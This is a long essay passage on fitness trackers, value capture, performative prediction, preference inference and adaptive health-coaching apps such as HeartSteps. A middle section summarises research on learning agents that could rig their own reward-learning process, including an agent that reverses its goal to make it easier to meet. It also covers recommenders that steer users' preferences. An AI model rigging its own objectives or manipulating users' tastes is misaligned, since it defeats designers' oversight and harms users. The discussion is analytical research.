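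A number may change what people attend to without changing their values, which is the most awkward possibility for Nguyen's account. Harford (2025), in *The relentless rule of my fitness tracker*, describes experiments by Linda Chang, Erika Kirgios, Sendhil Mullainathan and Katherine Milkman, who asked people to choose between pairs of options, such as two hotels or two interns. People consistently gave more weight to features expressed as numbers than to those described in words. They probably didn't acquire new values while answering, so a number can apparently sway a choice through attention alone. That explanation fits Nguyen's description of the vacation, in which clear metrics "swamped quieter considerations", equally well.

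His idea of application capture is a partial reply. If someone has judged every evening by its step count for years, it hardly matters that their "real" values survive unused. This reply works for lasting cases. But a distraction, unlike a standard someone has adopted, should fade when the number is out of sight. The story of John and Shelley doesn't show which they had.

In *The Score*, Nguyen puts more weight on who controls the scoring. Players can adopt a game's goal for an evening, often just to enjoy the struggle, and then drop it, but people who ignore their performance targets at work may lose their jobs. For those who can't quit, he recommends some ironic distance. A broadcaster, for example, can want to communicate, need subscribers to do it, and still be willing to trade some of them away.

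A tracker falls somewhere between a game and a job. People can take off a Fitbit without being fired, so the comparison with authoritarian institutions is a stretch. But tracking doesn't end the way a game does, because the step count starts again every morning. Understanding value capture doesn't fully protect people from it. After five years of work on the subject, Nguyen still catches himself wanting to reduce his son's screen time, although he knows how little the figure means. His own screen time once shot up because he was reading two translations of Kant on an iPad.

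### How users treat their goals

Nguyen says that value capture is common. He can cite a good deal of research for rankings and official indicators, but mostly anecdotes for trackers. In the Open Forum article, a researcher who has studied the harms of self-tracking for a decade still treats their frequency as an open question. Interviews can't establish how common these harms are, but they show what people do with their goals.

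For *Everyday Engagement*, Niess and Woźniak (2019) interviewed 18 tracker users and surveyed 162. Their model of how goals evolve has three levels. At the top are needs that people rarely put into words, such as feeling well in one's body. These give rise to goals that people can state, such as losing weight or being more active. At the bottom are the numbers they enter into a device, such as a daily step goal. In the model, change starts at the top and moves down, as long as users trust the number and reflect on how it relates to their needs and stated goals. Value capture would be a failure of this process, in which the number stays fixed and the person stops considering the goals and needs above it.

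Several of the people interviewed were clearly still consulting their own values. One woman had found her watch's exercise ring useful before her pregnancy but afterward no longer saw what she could learn from it. Another user called 10,000 steps for everyone "a stupid metric". A third had gone through phases of being "really obsessed with the steps", when she would walk around inside her apartment, and had since become obsessed with her weight. Niess presents her as someone whose numbers match her needs well. Nguyen would probably suspect value capture, and the interview doesn't show who is right.

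In the survey, 97% of users had a goal they could express without numbers, and 75% had set a numerical goal in the tracker. Two-thirds had at some point stopped tracking for more than a month, so most had been able to put the number aside for a time. People with application capture would also name a goal without numbers, so the 97% figure does not rule out that kind of capture.

Some users want no goal at all. *'I Don't Need a Goal'* (Niess, Woźniak and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 users in Europe and the United States with 19 in Egypt. The 18 match the earlier interviewees in age, job and device, so the two studies are not independent. Most of the Egyptian users did not actively use a goal, and three had none. One said she already knew which days were active. Another said, "I am the one in control," and followed the app's suggestions only when they suited her day.

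The Western users cared more about goals, but they did not simply obey them. A student who got upset at missing 10,000 steps lowered the goal to 8,000. An engineer who used to walk his dog for five minutes began taking it on a long walk whenever he was 2,000 steps short. The goal changed how long he walked the dog, but we can't tell whether he now judges a walk by its length. Niess and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to culture. They recruited some of the Egyptian users through a running group, whose members may already have had firm ideas about fitness.

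Users also differ in how much they trust their data. In two surveys, of 156 and 121 people, Shalawadi, van Koningsbruggen and Jensen (2024), in *Exploring Plural Perspectives in Self-Tracking Technologies*, found that respondents from countries such as Mexico and South Africa trusted their trackers less than respondents from countries such as Britain, and were more likely to consider how their mood or surroundings had affected the numbers. The less trusting group was also younger, by 12 years on average in the first survey, which may explain some of the difference.

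*Changing Health Goals with Personal Informatics* (2025) reports a survey of 80 people and interviews with 10, all of whom had recently changed a health goal. Their reasons included enjoyment, new priorities and things they had learned, and their tracking tools gave them little help with the change. The study shows that people do revise their goals for the kinds of reasons Nguyen recommends. It can't show how many never do, because it included only people who had changed a goal.

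Together, these studies suggest that many users keep their numbers under some kind of review and that capture is far from automatic. The studies don't show how often capture happens, and they rely on users' self-reports, where application capture would be hardest to detect.

### Calorie apps and eating-disorder symptoms

Interviews also can't separate the effects of tracking from differences between the people who take it up and those who don't. Research on calorie-counting apps can do this better because some of it is randomized. It measures symptoms of eating disorders, such as rigid dieting and preoccupation with weight. A fixation on numbers can be part of both these symptoms and value capture, though the two are not the same.

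*Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (Moody, Ross and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies with 10,584 participants. Most of the studies were surveys at a single point in time, and these fairly consistently linked tracking to disordered eating, strict dieting and excessive exercise. The experiments, which included three randomized trials, did not reproduce the link. One trial gave Fitbits to female students in Australia for ten days (262 participants), another had female students in the United States use the calorie counter MyFitnessPal for a month (192), and the third tested MyFitnessPal in New Zealand among people trying to lose weight (250).

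The American trial is informative because its researchers expected to find harm. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Tracking Our Lives Study*, records their prediction that the app would raise the risk of eating disorders. The published report, *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App* (2021), found no effect on mental health or health behaviors. However, *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, a later paper on the same participants, reports that the researchers had excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, had scored as high risk, or had tracked their diet in the past year. They had good ethical reasons, but this meant testing the app on the women it was least likely to harm.

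A trial of this size would also miss a serious harm to a small minority. Suppose an app raises symptoms by one standard deviation in 1 user out of 20 and has no effect on the rest. The average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, but with 100 people in each group, a difference normally has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant.

In *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) studied 24 women with symptoms of eating disorders. They reported that diet and fitness apps triggered or worsened their symptoms, partly through a fixation on numbers. In an earlier study of patients, 75% believed that MyFitnessPal had contributed to their eating disorder. These accounts deserve serious attention, but patients can't observe what would have happened to them without the app, and samples of patients leave out everyone who used it without trouble.

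Studies that follow people over time fall between the surveys and the trials. Hahn (2024) and four colleagues followed 138 young adults from 2018 to 2022. After adjustment for earlier behavior, those who had used weight-management apps later reported about 0.9 more disordered weight-control behaviors, out of a possible nine, than those who had not. The association for healthy-eating apps was weaker and just missed statistical significance. The participants came from a larger group of 1,446, in which *Using apps to self monitor diet and physical activity* had already linked app use to disordered weight control among both women and men.

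Hahn's result is suggestive but weak. Only a fifth of the people invited took part, and the study included about 20 comparisons between types of use and outcomes. If those comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. Someone who downloads an app to lose weight may also have been about to diet harder anyway. But Hahn cites two studies in which disordered eating did not consistently predict later app use, so people with disordered eating seeking out apps probably don't account for the whole link.

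Design may also matter. *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes*, an analysis of data from a year-long trial, concludes that recording one's weight does not contribute to disordered eating when reminders are few and unobtrusive. In *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies*, Wallace, Koebbel and Heath (2025) reviewed 15 studies of people without a clinical diagnosis and found disordered eating and compulsive exercise, but also pride in reaching goals. Another recurring theme was the "reification" of data, or treating a number as if it were the thing it measures, which is close to application capture.

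On this evidence, calorie apps probably don't cause fixation in most people within a few months. People prone to fixation are probably overrepresented among users, and the apps may make some of them worse. Even the reassuring conclusion is limited, because someone who has calmly begun to judge every meal by its calories might score as healthy on a questionnaire about eating disorders.

### Tim Harford's running watch

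Tim Harford, who writes about economics for the *Financial Times*, didn't run for the first 49 years of his life. He then joined a weekly 5-kilometer community run, which at first took him more than half an hour, and later bought a cheap running watch. The watch motivated him to train several times a week and to run 10 miles or more. He also signed up for the London Marathon, which he says he would never have done without the watch.

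The same watch barely registers a hard session at the gym, and Harford has to count his own pull-ups. He says he is constantly drawn away from exercise that might do him good but doesn't "count". Sometimes a friend suggests a run at the wrong distance or pace for the watch's training plan. Harford thinks it is almost always better to go with the friend, but admits he doesn't always do it.

Harford's case meets Nguyen's first two conditions. He has rich reasons for running, including friendship and the memory of a young woman who died of cancer, and the watch gives him a simplified version of success. The third condition is harder to apply. The watch affects some of his decisions but hasn't taken over his judgment, since he still believes that the run with the friend would have been better. Someone with application capture would think the solo run had been the right choice.

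Harford reviews the number carefully, finds it wanting and sometimes follows it anyway, so this isn't quite a proxy under review either. It looks more like ordinary weakness of will, though unusually the temptation is to train. He calls the watch "a means to an end" and says he only has to remember that, but his own account suggests that remembering isn't always enough.

The watch doesn't seem to have been bad for him. He is much fitter, though he has missed a few runs with friends and neglected some pull-ups. He is also a professional skeptic about statistics, so other runners may be slower to notice the watch's influence. And the watch's record would misrepresent what he values, because it includes the runs he did alone and leaves out the ones he turned down.

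## Why behavior is poor evidence of preference once the observer has shaped it

Tim Harford's watch doesn't record the runs he turned down. A fuller record would include them, but even a complete record can mislead if the device that keeps it has also changed the behavior. A program learning from such a record has to work out how much of the behavior comes from the person and how much from the program's own earlier actions, and the record often doesn't contain enough information to tell.

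### Three explanations for 8,500 steps

Suppose the hypothetical walker used to average 6,000 steps an evening and now averages 8,500 with the coach's display on. A simple equation covers several ways this could have happened:

steps = 6,000 + 1,000w + 1,000mD

Here w is the change in how much the walker likes walking, and m is the pull of the display. D is 1 when the display is on and 0 when it is off.

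| What happened | w | m | Steps with display on | Steps with display off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walker likes walking more | 2.5 | 0 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| The walker likes walking as much as before, and the display adds steps | 0 | 2.5 | 8,500 | 6,000 |
| The walker likes walking less, and the display more than makes up for it | −1 | 3.5 | 8,500 | 5,000 |

While the display is on, the record shows only the sum of w and m, which is 2.5 in every row. Another year of such evenings would make the estimate of that sum more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it between w and m. Statisticians call this a failure of identification.

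The rows call for different responses. If the walker has come to love walking, the coach has done well and could now switch itself off. If the walker likes walking less, the coach has made walking less enjoyable while its data showed a success. (Etkin's readers, who read less once the page count was gone, may have been in this position.) A program whose model has no term for the display's effect attributes the whole increase in walking to liking, and so assumes the first row is correct.

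The coach created this gap in the data by never turning the display off. Anything else a program never varies creates a similar gap. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), a mathematical study of how people discover their tastes, shows that someone who tries goods only one at a time can't learn how much more or less they are worth together than separately. A coach that always sends the walker out alone would likewise never learn what the neighbor's company adds to a walk, even if it could detect company.

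### Forecasts that people act on

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves false, as when an app tells drivers that a road is clear and enough of them take it to cause congestion.

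The worry is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy, because businesses would react to any forecast they trusted and make it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in an overview also titled *Performative Prediction*, recount that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s. They showed that if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has seen it. The proof can be drawn as a graph of the outcome against the forecast inside a square. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

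A self-confirming forecast like this may say little about what people would otherwise have done. Suppose the coach now shows the walker a forecast, p, of their daily steps, and the walker treats it partly as a target, so that

steps = 4,000 + 0.5p

The coach starts from the old average and forecasts 6,000 steps. The walker takes 7,000. The coach retrains on the new data and forecasts 7,000, and the walker takes 7,500. The next forecast, 7,500, leads to 7,750 steps. Each round halves the gap to 8,000, where the forecast and the outcome agree.

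The coach's error falls from 1,000 steps to 500, then 250, and finally to zero, but the walker now takes 2,000 more steps than before the forecasts began. A developer who checked only the coach's accuracy would see the improvement and miss the change in the walker.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a resting place performatively stable. To define this, let risk(θ, φ) be the average error of model θ on the data people produce while model φ is in use. A model θ is stable if

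risk(θ, θ) ≤ risk(θ′, θ) for every other model θ′.

It is performatively optimal if

risk(θ, θ) ≤ risk(θ′, θ′) for every other model θ′.

Developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on data they already have and seeing whether it changes. To check whether it is optimal, they would need to know how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

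Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the error measure is well behaved and people's behavior responds weakly enough to changes in the model. In the walker's case, the strength of that response is 0.5. If it were 1.2, the forecasts would climb from 6,000 to 11,200 to 17,440, and the walker would presumably stop using the coach.

The most accurate forecast can also differ from the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. As an illustration, suppose that announcing a probability of 0.5 + θ for heads makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But announcing 83% gives a lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188). That forecast is too high, since the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time, but the coin is more biased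 and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving accuracy this way "steering", and distinguish it from "learning", which means fitting people as they currently are.

Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned what people are like. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one, and one where retraining converges on the worst. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples where predictions match the odds of each outcome exactly but explain none of the variation between people. This could happen if a forecast of 50% for everybody turned each person's outcome into a coin toss.

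Behavior can become poor evidence of preference even when nobody manipulates the numbers, as people often do in cases of Goodhart's law. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), points out that drivers who follow a traffic forecast make it less accurate without trying to manipulate it.

### What the coach could learn from its old forecasts

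The stable coach has lost its error signal, but it may still have useful records. At the resting point, a forecast of 8,000 always goes with 8,000 steps. This fits both the true rule, 4,000 + 0.5p, and a rule in which the walker does 8,000 steps whatever the forecast. The earlier rounds can separate the two rules, because steps rose from 7,000 to 7,500 when the forecast rose from 6,000 to 7,000, which gives the 0.5. This works only if the coach stored the forecasts it displayed and nothing else, such as the weather or the walker's fitness, changed between the rounds.

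Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study this question with an equation of the same form, a base value plus a multiple of the forecast. They prove that if a program computes its forecast from a person's characteristics by a fixed rule, researchers cannot in general use the data to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of those characteristics. For example, a keen walker gets a high forecast and walks a lot, and either the keenness or the forecast could be the cause.

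Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also find three situations in which separation is possible: the program adds some randomness to its forecasts, it issues forecasts in coarse steps so that nearly identical people receive different ones, or its forecasting rule is more complicated than the real relationship between people's characteristics and their behavior. All three depend on keeping the forecasts, which the researchers consider a change from standard data collection.

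As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the basic theory of performative prediction has no memory. It assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first they had met, so the same model always gets the same response. But someone whose preferences have changed may respond differently to a display they have seen before, or keep walking without it. The theory therefore describes a display's influence on behavior better than it describes a lasting change in what someone likes. Newer versions add memory, which brings them closer to the walker's case.

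### How far a system can move people

If a program barely affects its users, their behavior is still decent evidence of what they want. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a way to measure the effect. Performative power is the largest average change that a firm could cause in its users' data through any action open to it:

P = max over actions f of the average, across users u, of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

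Here z(u) is a user's data as things stand, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and "dist" is whatever measure of difference the investigator chooses, such as hours spent watching one kind of video. (The formal definition uses a supremum, which covers cases where no single action reaches the maximum.)

Nobody can test every action a firm could take, but testing any one gives a lower bound on the firm's power to change what people do. For example, an experimenter can swap the top two items on a page and count how many people click on something different. In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues analyze, power is highest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user. It falls when people have alternatives, and reaches zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. A firm with a lot of power may gain by steering its users, but one with little power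 can do no better than learn from its data.

In the walker's case, one available action is to switch off the display, which would change the step count by 0, 2,500 or 3,500, depending on which row of the table is true. Testing this would therefore reveal a lot about the display's current effect. But a result of zero wouldn't show that the coach had never influenced the walker, because the display may have caused the new liking months ago and since become unnecessary. Performative power measures changes in data at one point in time, but influence on preferences can outlast the action that produced it.

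*Performative Power in Science*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Van Basshuysen, attributes the power of a scientific forecast to how many people it reaches, whether they believe it and how relevant it is to them. It also separates reactions to a published result from reactions to being studied. Similarly, a self-tracking coach that hid its forecast but kept counting would prevent reactions to the forecast but not reactions to being tracked.

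### Separating what people want from how they choose

Evenings without the display separate the three rows of the table only because the equation assumes that liking affects steps in the same way whether the display is on or off. If the walker does 5,000 steps with the display off, the equation implies a loss of liking. But the walker may enjoy walking as much as ever and, after months of prompts, no longer remember to go out without one.

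Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is general. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, π = p(R). Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behavior no matter what the person wants.

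This is worse than the problem of the missing evenings because further observation could not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often deal with competing explanations by choosing the simplest, but that doesn't work here either. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
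- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails perfectly.

For any sensible account of a person, there is a roughly equally simple one in which the person wants the opposite of everything and is systematically bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every human bias. The results about simplicity depend on measuring it in a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable".

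In a poker game, opposite motives can lead to the same action. Suppose Alice holds a strong hand and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet. She might call because she wants to win money and thinks, from the cards, that her hand is better. Or she might call because she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and thinks, from his confidence, that his hand is better. Seeing how she reached the decision could reveal her motive, but only to someone who already knew what the steps in her reasoning meant.

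An appendix to the paper describes a case close to the walker's, in which a person acts one way when left alone and another way after a program intervenes, for instance with manipulative advertising. Three explanations fit the behavior equally well. In the first, the person is rational throughout and now wants something new. In the second, the program has overridden the person's reasoning but happens to make them do exactly what they would now want. In the third, the person wants what they always wanted, and the program is making them act against it.

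Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a program overrides someone's preferences when it leads them to behave in a way that scores badly on their real reward function. This definition captures the idea of manipulation, but an observer can't use it to detect manipulation from behavior alone, because calculating the score requires the real reward function. They also acknowledge that the definition has no natural default. A program that fails to make an irrational person more rational also counts as overriding that person's preferences.

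People do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Their result doesn't show that such assumptions are hard to find for ordinary cases. Assuming that people usually don't do what they hate would rule out the mirror image. The display is a harder case because people disagree about which responses to it are mistakes. Harford thinks he was wrong to choose his watch's training plan over a run with a friend, but another runner might see the same choice as commitment.

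*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) uses a simulation to show what can happen when a program makes no such distinction. Each day a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys, and five relate to tricks that work on the user, such as cliffhangers. When a system knew both sets of features and aimed for completed views, users finished about 77% of its videos. The average value to users was about −2.4, where zero means the video was worth as much as what they would otherwise have done. When a system picked the video each user would most enjoy, users finished only 46% of its videos, but the value was about +3.

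Systems that began with less information moved toward the first result as they learned. One that began with information only about what users enjoyed served them relatively well at first, then worse as it learned which tricks worked. The numbers come from simulated users and a formula that gives tricks and enjoyment equal weight in deciding what people watch, so they aren't estimates of the harm any real service does. But they show that a record of completed views can improve while users do worse, even if nobody's preferences change.

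### Learning processes that an agent can rig

So far the program has distorted its evidence by accident, but a program that learns its goal while pursuing it may also have an incentive to learn one goal rather than another. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who is choosing between banking and medicine and will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is easier to succeed in and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

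If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing the parent. This makes the learning process riggable, which means that the reward function the learner can expect to end up with depends on the learner's own actions. If both parents would give the same answer, asking merely reveals a fact. The process is then uninfluenceable, and its conclusions have the form

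P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over possible environments μ.

Here h is the history of what the learner has done and seen. The learner's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, which affects the second factor, but they can't affect the first, which specifies the right reward function in each environment.

Some processes fall between the two. Suppose each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. Choosing which parent to ask no longer changes the odds, so the process is unriggable, but if the parents disagree, the child's choice still decides the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show that this can be just as bad as rigging. A coin toss decides which side an agent plays, and the agent is supposed to want that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this rule. If it does, the chance that it will want white to win is still 50%,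 but it will always want its own side to lose, which is much easier to arrange.

They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where an agent could ask a parent which career to choose, collect money as a banker or collect a stethoscope as a doctor. In one version both parents would say "doctor", and the agent's model of the world included this, but the agent never asked. Until it heard an answer, its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. By the standard the parents would have given, it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. In another version the agent made a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict, because its rule counted only answers it had received.

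A coach that learned how far the walker wants to go by counting steps would, by definition, be riggable in the second row of the table. If the display were on, it would conclude that the walker wants to do 8,500 steps, and if it were off, 6,000. The coach would actually rig the result only if it also planned ahead and scored better under one conclusion than the other.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on something the agent can't influence. If an agent is told to pursue whatever goal someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If it is told instead to pursue the goal someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so no longer changes its goal. A designer can convert any learning process this way by picking a default course of action and having the agent estimate what the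 process would have concluded if the agent had followed that course. On the grid, agents built this way went straight to the right object when they could already predict the answer.

The remedy has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance and give up an easy way to correct mistakes. The designers also have to define their terms so that a machine can apply them, including what counts as a parent and as asking.

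For the walker, the obvious version would be for the coach to serve whatever the walker would have wanted without it. Because nobody can observe that, the coach would have to estimate it from a model of how the walker's tastes would have developed, which brings back the choice between the three rows in a new form. Even if the estimate is protected from the coach's influence, the coach may still change the walker's actual tastes along the way.

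Another problem is that the process ignores changes people are glad of. *AI models inherently alter "human values"*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical YouTube viewer called Gail who starts with a casual interest in archery and a liking for ukulele covers of video game music. After three months of recommendations, Gail has entered an archery tournament and finds the covers grating. A recommender that kept to Gail's original interests would still suggest them. Real people also find hobbies through recommendations.

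### Models that let preferences change

Another approach is to model how preferences change. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) do this for recommender systems, using three effects from psychology. They represent a user's tastes at time t as a list of numbers, π(t), and the recommended item as another list, v(t).

The first effect is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

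π(t+1) = π(t) + γ(v(t) − π(t))

Each recommendation moves the user's tastes a fraction γ of the remaining distance toward the item. If γ is 0.1, showing the same item ten times moves them about 65% of the way. (Tomašev and colleagues' model uses an equation of the same form for the pull of an assistant's estimate.) In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, people saw pictures of invented products, and their liking for a product's proportions rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with each showing. The rise was only 0.03 when something drew attention to the unfamiliar product.

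The second model uses operant conditioning, in which people turn toward things that were better than they expected and away from those that were worse. The third uses hedonic adaptation, in which feelings drift back to a baseline whatever the system shows. One study of adaptation found that people's enjoyment of a song fell 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in.

In simulations, the three effects produce different patterns. Under mere exposure, a system that always recommends the item with the highest predicted rating ends up showing one item repeatedly, and the user's tastes converge on it. The record then looks as if the system had discovered the user's favorite. Under conditioning, the user swings between enthusiasm and boredom. Under adaptation, tastes return to where they started.

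This is progress, because a model with fixed preferences cannot represent such differences. It also shows why the usual measures of success can fail. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that deliberately kept users' tastes moving in one direction, which few users would have asked for. When exposure could change tastes, this recommender scored higher than a standard one on both engagement and variety.

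But the psychological effects in these models are assumptions, and Curmei and colleagues did not test the models on data from a working recommender. They know of no psychological evidence for the swings that their conditioning model predicts, and say the swings may reveal a weakness in the equation. Most of the experiments they cite on exposure and adaptation lasted minutes or days, which makes them weak evidence of what a year of recommendations does.

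*A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) estimates what people prefer from how intensively they chose it before. By its figures, a cautious streaming service might recommend comedies only to users for whom comedies had a relative intensity of 82/99 in the past. The paper leaves preferences that change over time for later work. If the service's recommendations had led users to choose many of those comedies, the estimate would include the service's influence without identifying it.

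*Stay or Stray* (2026) models a recommender and its users together, and notes that researchers have largely not explored how the two develop jointly. In its model, users return more often after good recommendations and less often after bad ones, so a group the system serves badly gradually disappears from the training data. But the model keeps users' preferences fixed. A complete account of the walker would need to include both changes in preference and users leaving, since people whose enjoyment a coach had spoiled might be the first to delete it.

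The closest match to the walker's equation is *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026), which divides a user's preferences into a stable part and a part that varies with the environment. More than one division would otherwise fit the same data, so the method restricts the mathematical form of the environment's effect. The walker's equation has a similar restriction, that the display can add steps only while it is on. Such a restriction can separate lasting tastes from passing ones, but it doesn't show where the lasting ones came from. If a coach's display had created a liking for walking that lasted after the display was turned off, such a model would probably count that liking as part of the walker's stable taste.

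## Fitness coaches that learn from the people they prompt

The walker's coach is hypothetical, but researchers have spent about a decade building something close to it. HeartSteps is a phone app that takes step counts from a wristband and sends people suggestions to walk. In its later versions, a learning algorithm decides when to send them. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four trials of HeartSteps have run since 2015. Its designers have published what the algorithm rewards, so we can check what information a real coach has about the people it is meant to change.

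### Random suggestions, five times a day

In the first trial, 44 adults used HeartSteps for six weeks. They chose five times of day when a suggestion might be useful, such as the morning commute or after dinner. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that at each of these "decision points", the app had a 60% probability of sending a suggestion and otherwise sent nothing. The suggestions proposed either a walk or a break from sitting. The outcome was the number of steps the person took in the next 30 minutes.

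Researchers call this a micro-randomized trial. An ordinary trial randomizes each person once, but this one could randomize the same person about 210 times. Because the suggestions were randomized, comparing the half hours that followed one with the other half hours shows what a suggestion did. This partly solves the problem of learning from behavior the observer has shaped, because it measures how much of the walking came from the suggestions.

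On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253, a gain of 14% that narrowly missed statistical significance. Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to take a break from sitting had no detectable effect. The benefit of walking suggestions faded over the six weeks, from 271 added steps at the start of the trial, more than four times the average.

The trial doesn't show why the effect faded. People may have grown tired of the messages, or they may have started walking at those times without being prompted. Only the new habit would be a success, but either explanation would shrink the difference in steps between prompted and unprompted half hours. A habit should also increase steps in unprompted half hours, but so could warmer weather or the wristband, which everyone wore.

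*Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients* reports on VALENTINE, a six-month trial with the same design for people starting cardiac rehabilitation. Four times a day, the trial randomized whether each participant received a text message on a smartwatch. The texts increased activity early in the program.

### An algorithm that learns when to prompt

For the second trial, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues replaced the fixed odds with an algorithm that learns separately about each user and updates its estimates every night (*Personalized HeartSteps*, 2019). Its reward is the logarithm of the steps taken in the half hour after a decision point, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

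The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would add to this reward in the user's current circumstances. It considers where the user is, how much they use the app, how much their steps around that time of day have varied over the past week, and how many suggestions they have had lately. It represents recent suggestions by a number called the dosage:

X(t+1) = 0.95 · X(t) + s(t)

Here X(t) is the dosage at decision point t, and s(t) is 1 if the app sends any suggestion before the next decision point and 0 otherwise. With constant prompting, the dosage climbs toward 20. A single suggestion's contribution halves in less than three days, and less than 3% of it remains after two weeks.

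Liao and colleagues included the dosage because the first trial had shown that suggestions worked less well after heavy prompting, and that people then walked less later on. The algorithm uses it to estimate a delayed cost, which is the future reward it would lose by sending a suggestion now. It then applies this rule:

P(send) = P(immediate gain > delayed cost), kept between 0.1 and 0.8

If the algorithm calculates a 70% chance that a suggestion's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, it sends one with a probability of 70%. Limits on this probability keep the algorithm from becoming fully predictable, so researchers always have both prompted and unprompted half hours to compare.

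The algorithm measures burden only through the delayed cost, which is in the same unit as the reward. If the messages irritate a user who still walks just as much, that irritation adds nothing to the delayed cost. The model includes neither the user's enjoyment nor their goals, although other parts of the app deal with goals. For example, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long HeartSteps trial in which users plan how they will be active and set activity goals.

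Liao and colleagues reported early results from eight people. Seven walked more in the half hours after decision points than in a first week without the app, and the average gain across all eight was 125 steps. This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of the app's novelty or a change in the weather.

Results from two of the eight people revealed weaknesses in the algorithm. One person walked slightly less than before, and the estimated benefit of prompting them fell below zero, but the app kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. The other responded strongly at first, then began to respond less around July 10, after many suggestions, but the algorithm did not start to cut back on suggestions until July 16. Liao and colleagues set out to correct both problems.

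The later trials were longer. Xu and colleagues report that the second had 59 people for six months, the third 60 for nine months and the fourth 79 for a year. They describe the people in the second trial as cardiac patients, while Liao and colleagues say they had mildly raised blood pressure. *Did we personalize?* (2023) analyzes data from 91 HeartSteps users to examine whether the algorithm really adapted to individuals, since an algorithm that makes random choices can seem to treat people differently by chance.

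### Four weeks of watching a fitter self

Step counts can't show whether people's enjoyment changed as the suggestions lost their effect. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured both performance and enjoyment for another kind of prompt. Software put each participant's face onto video of a fitter person exercising, and participants watched the clips every day before doing wall-sits and crunches to exhaustion. The clips were personalized but did not adapt to people's responses, so the study provides more evidence about personalized prompts than about coaches that learn.

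The first experiment lasted a week and had 28 participants. Nine watched the videos, ten heard encouragement in a cloned version of their own voice, and nine, the control group, received neither. The voice had no reliable effect, and many people found it funny or distracting. By the end of the week, crunch counts had risen from each person's first day by 62 percentage points more in the video group than in the control group. The two groups did not reliably differ on wall-sits.

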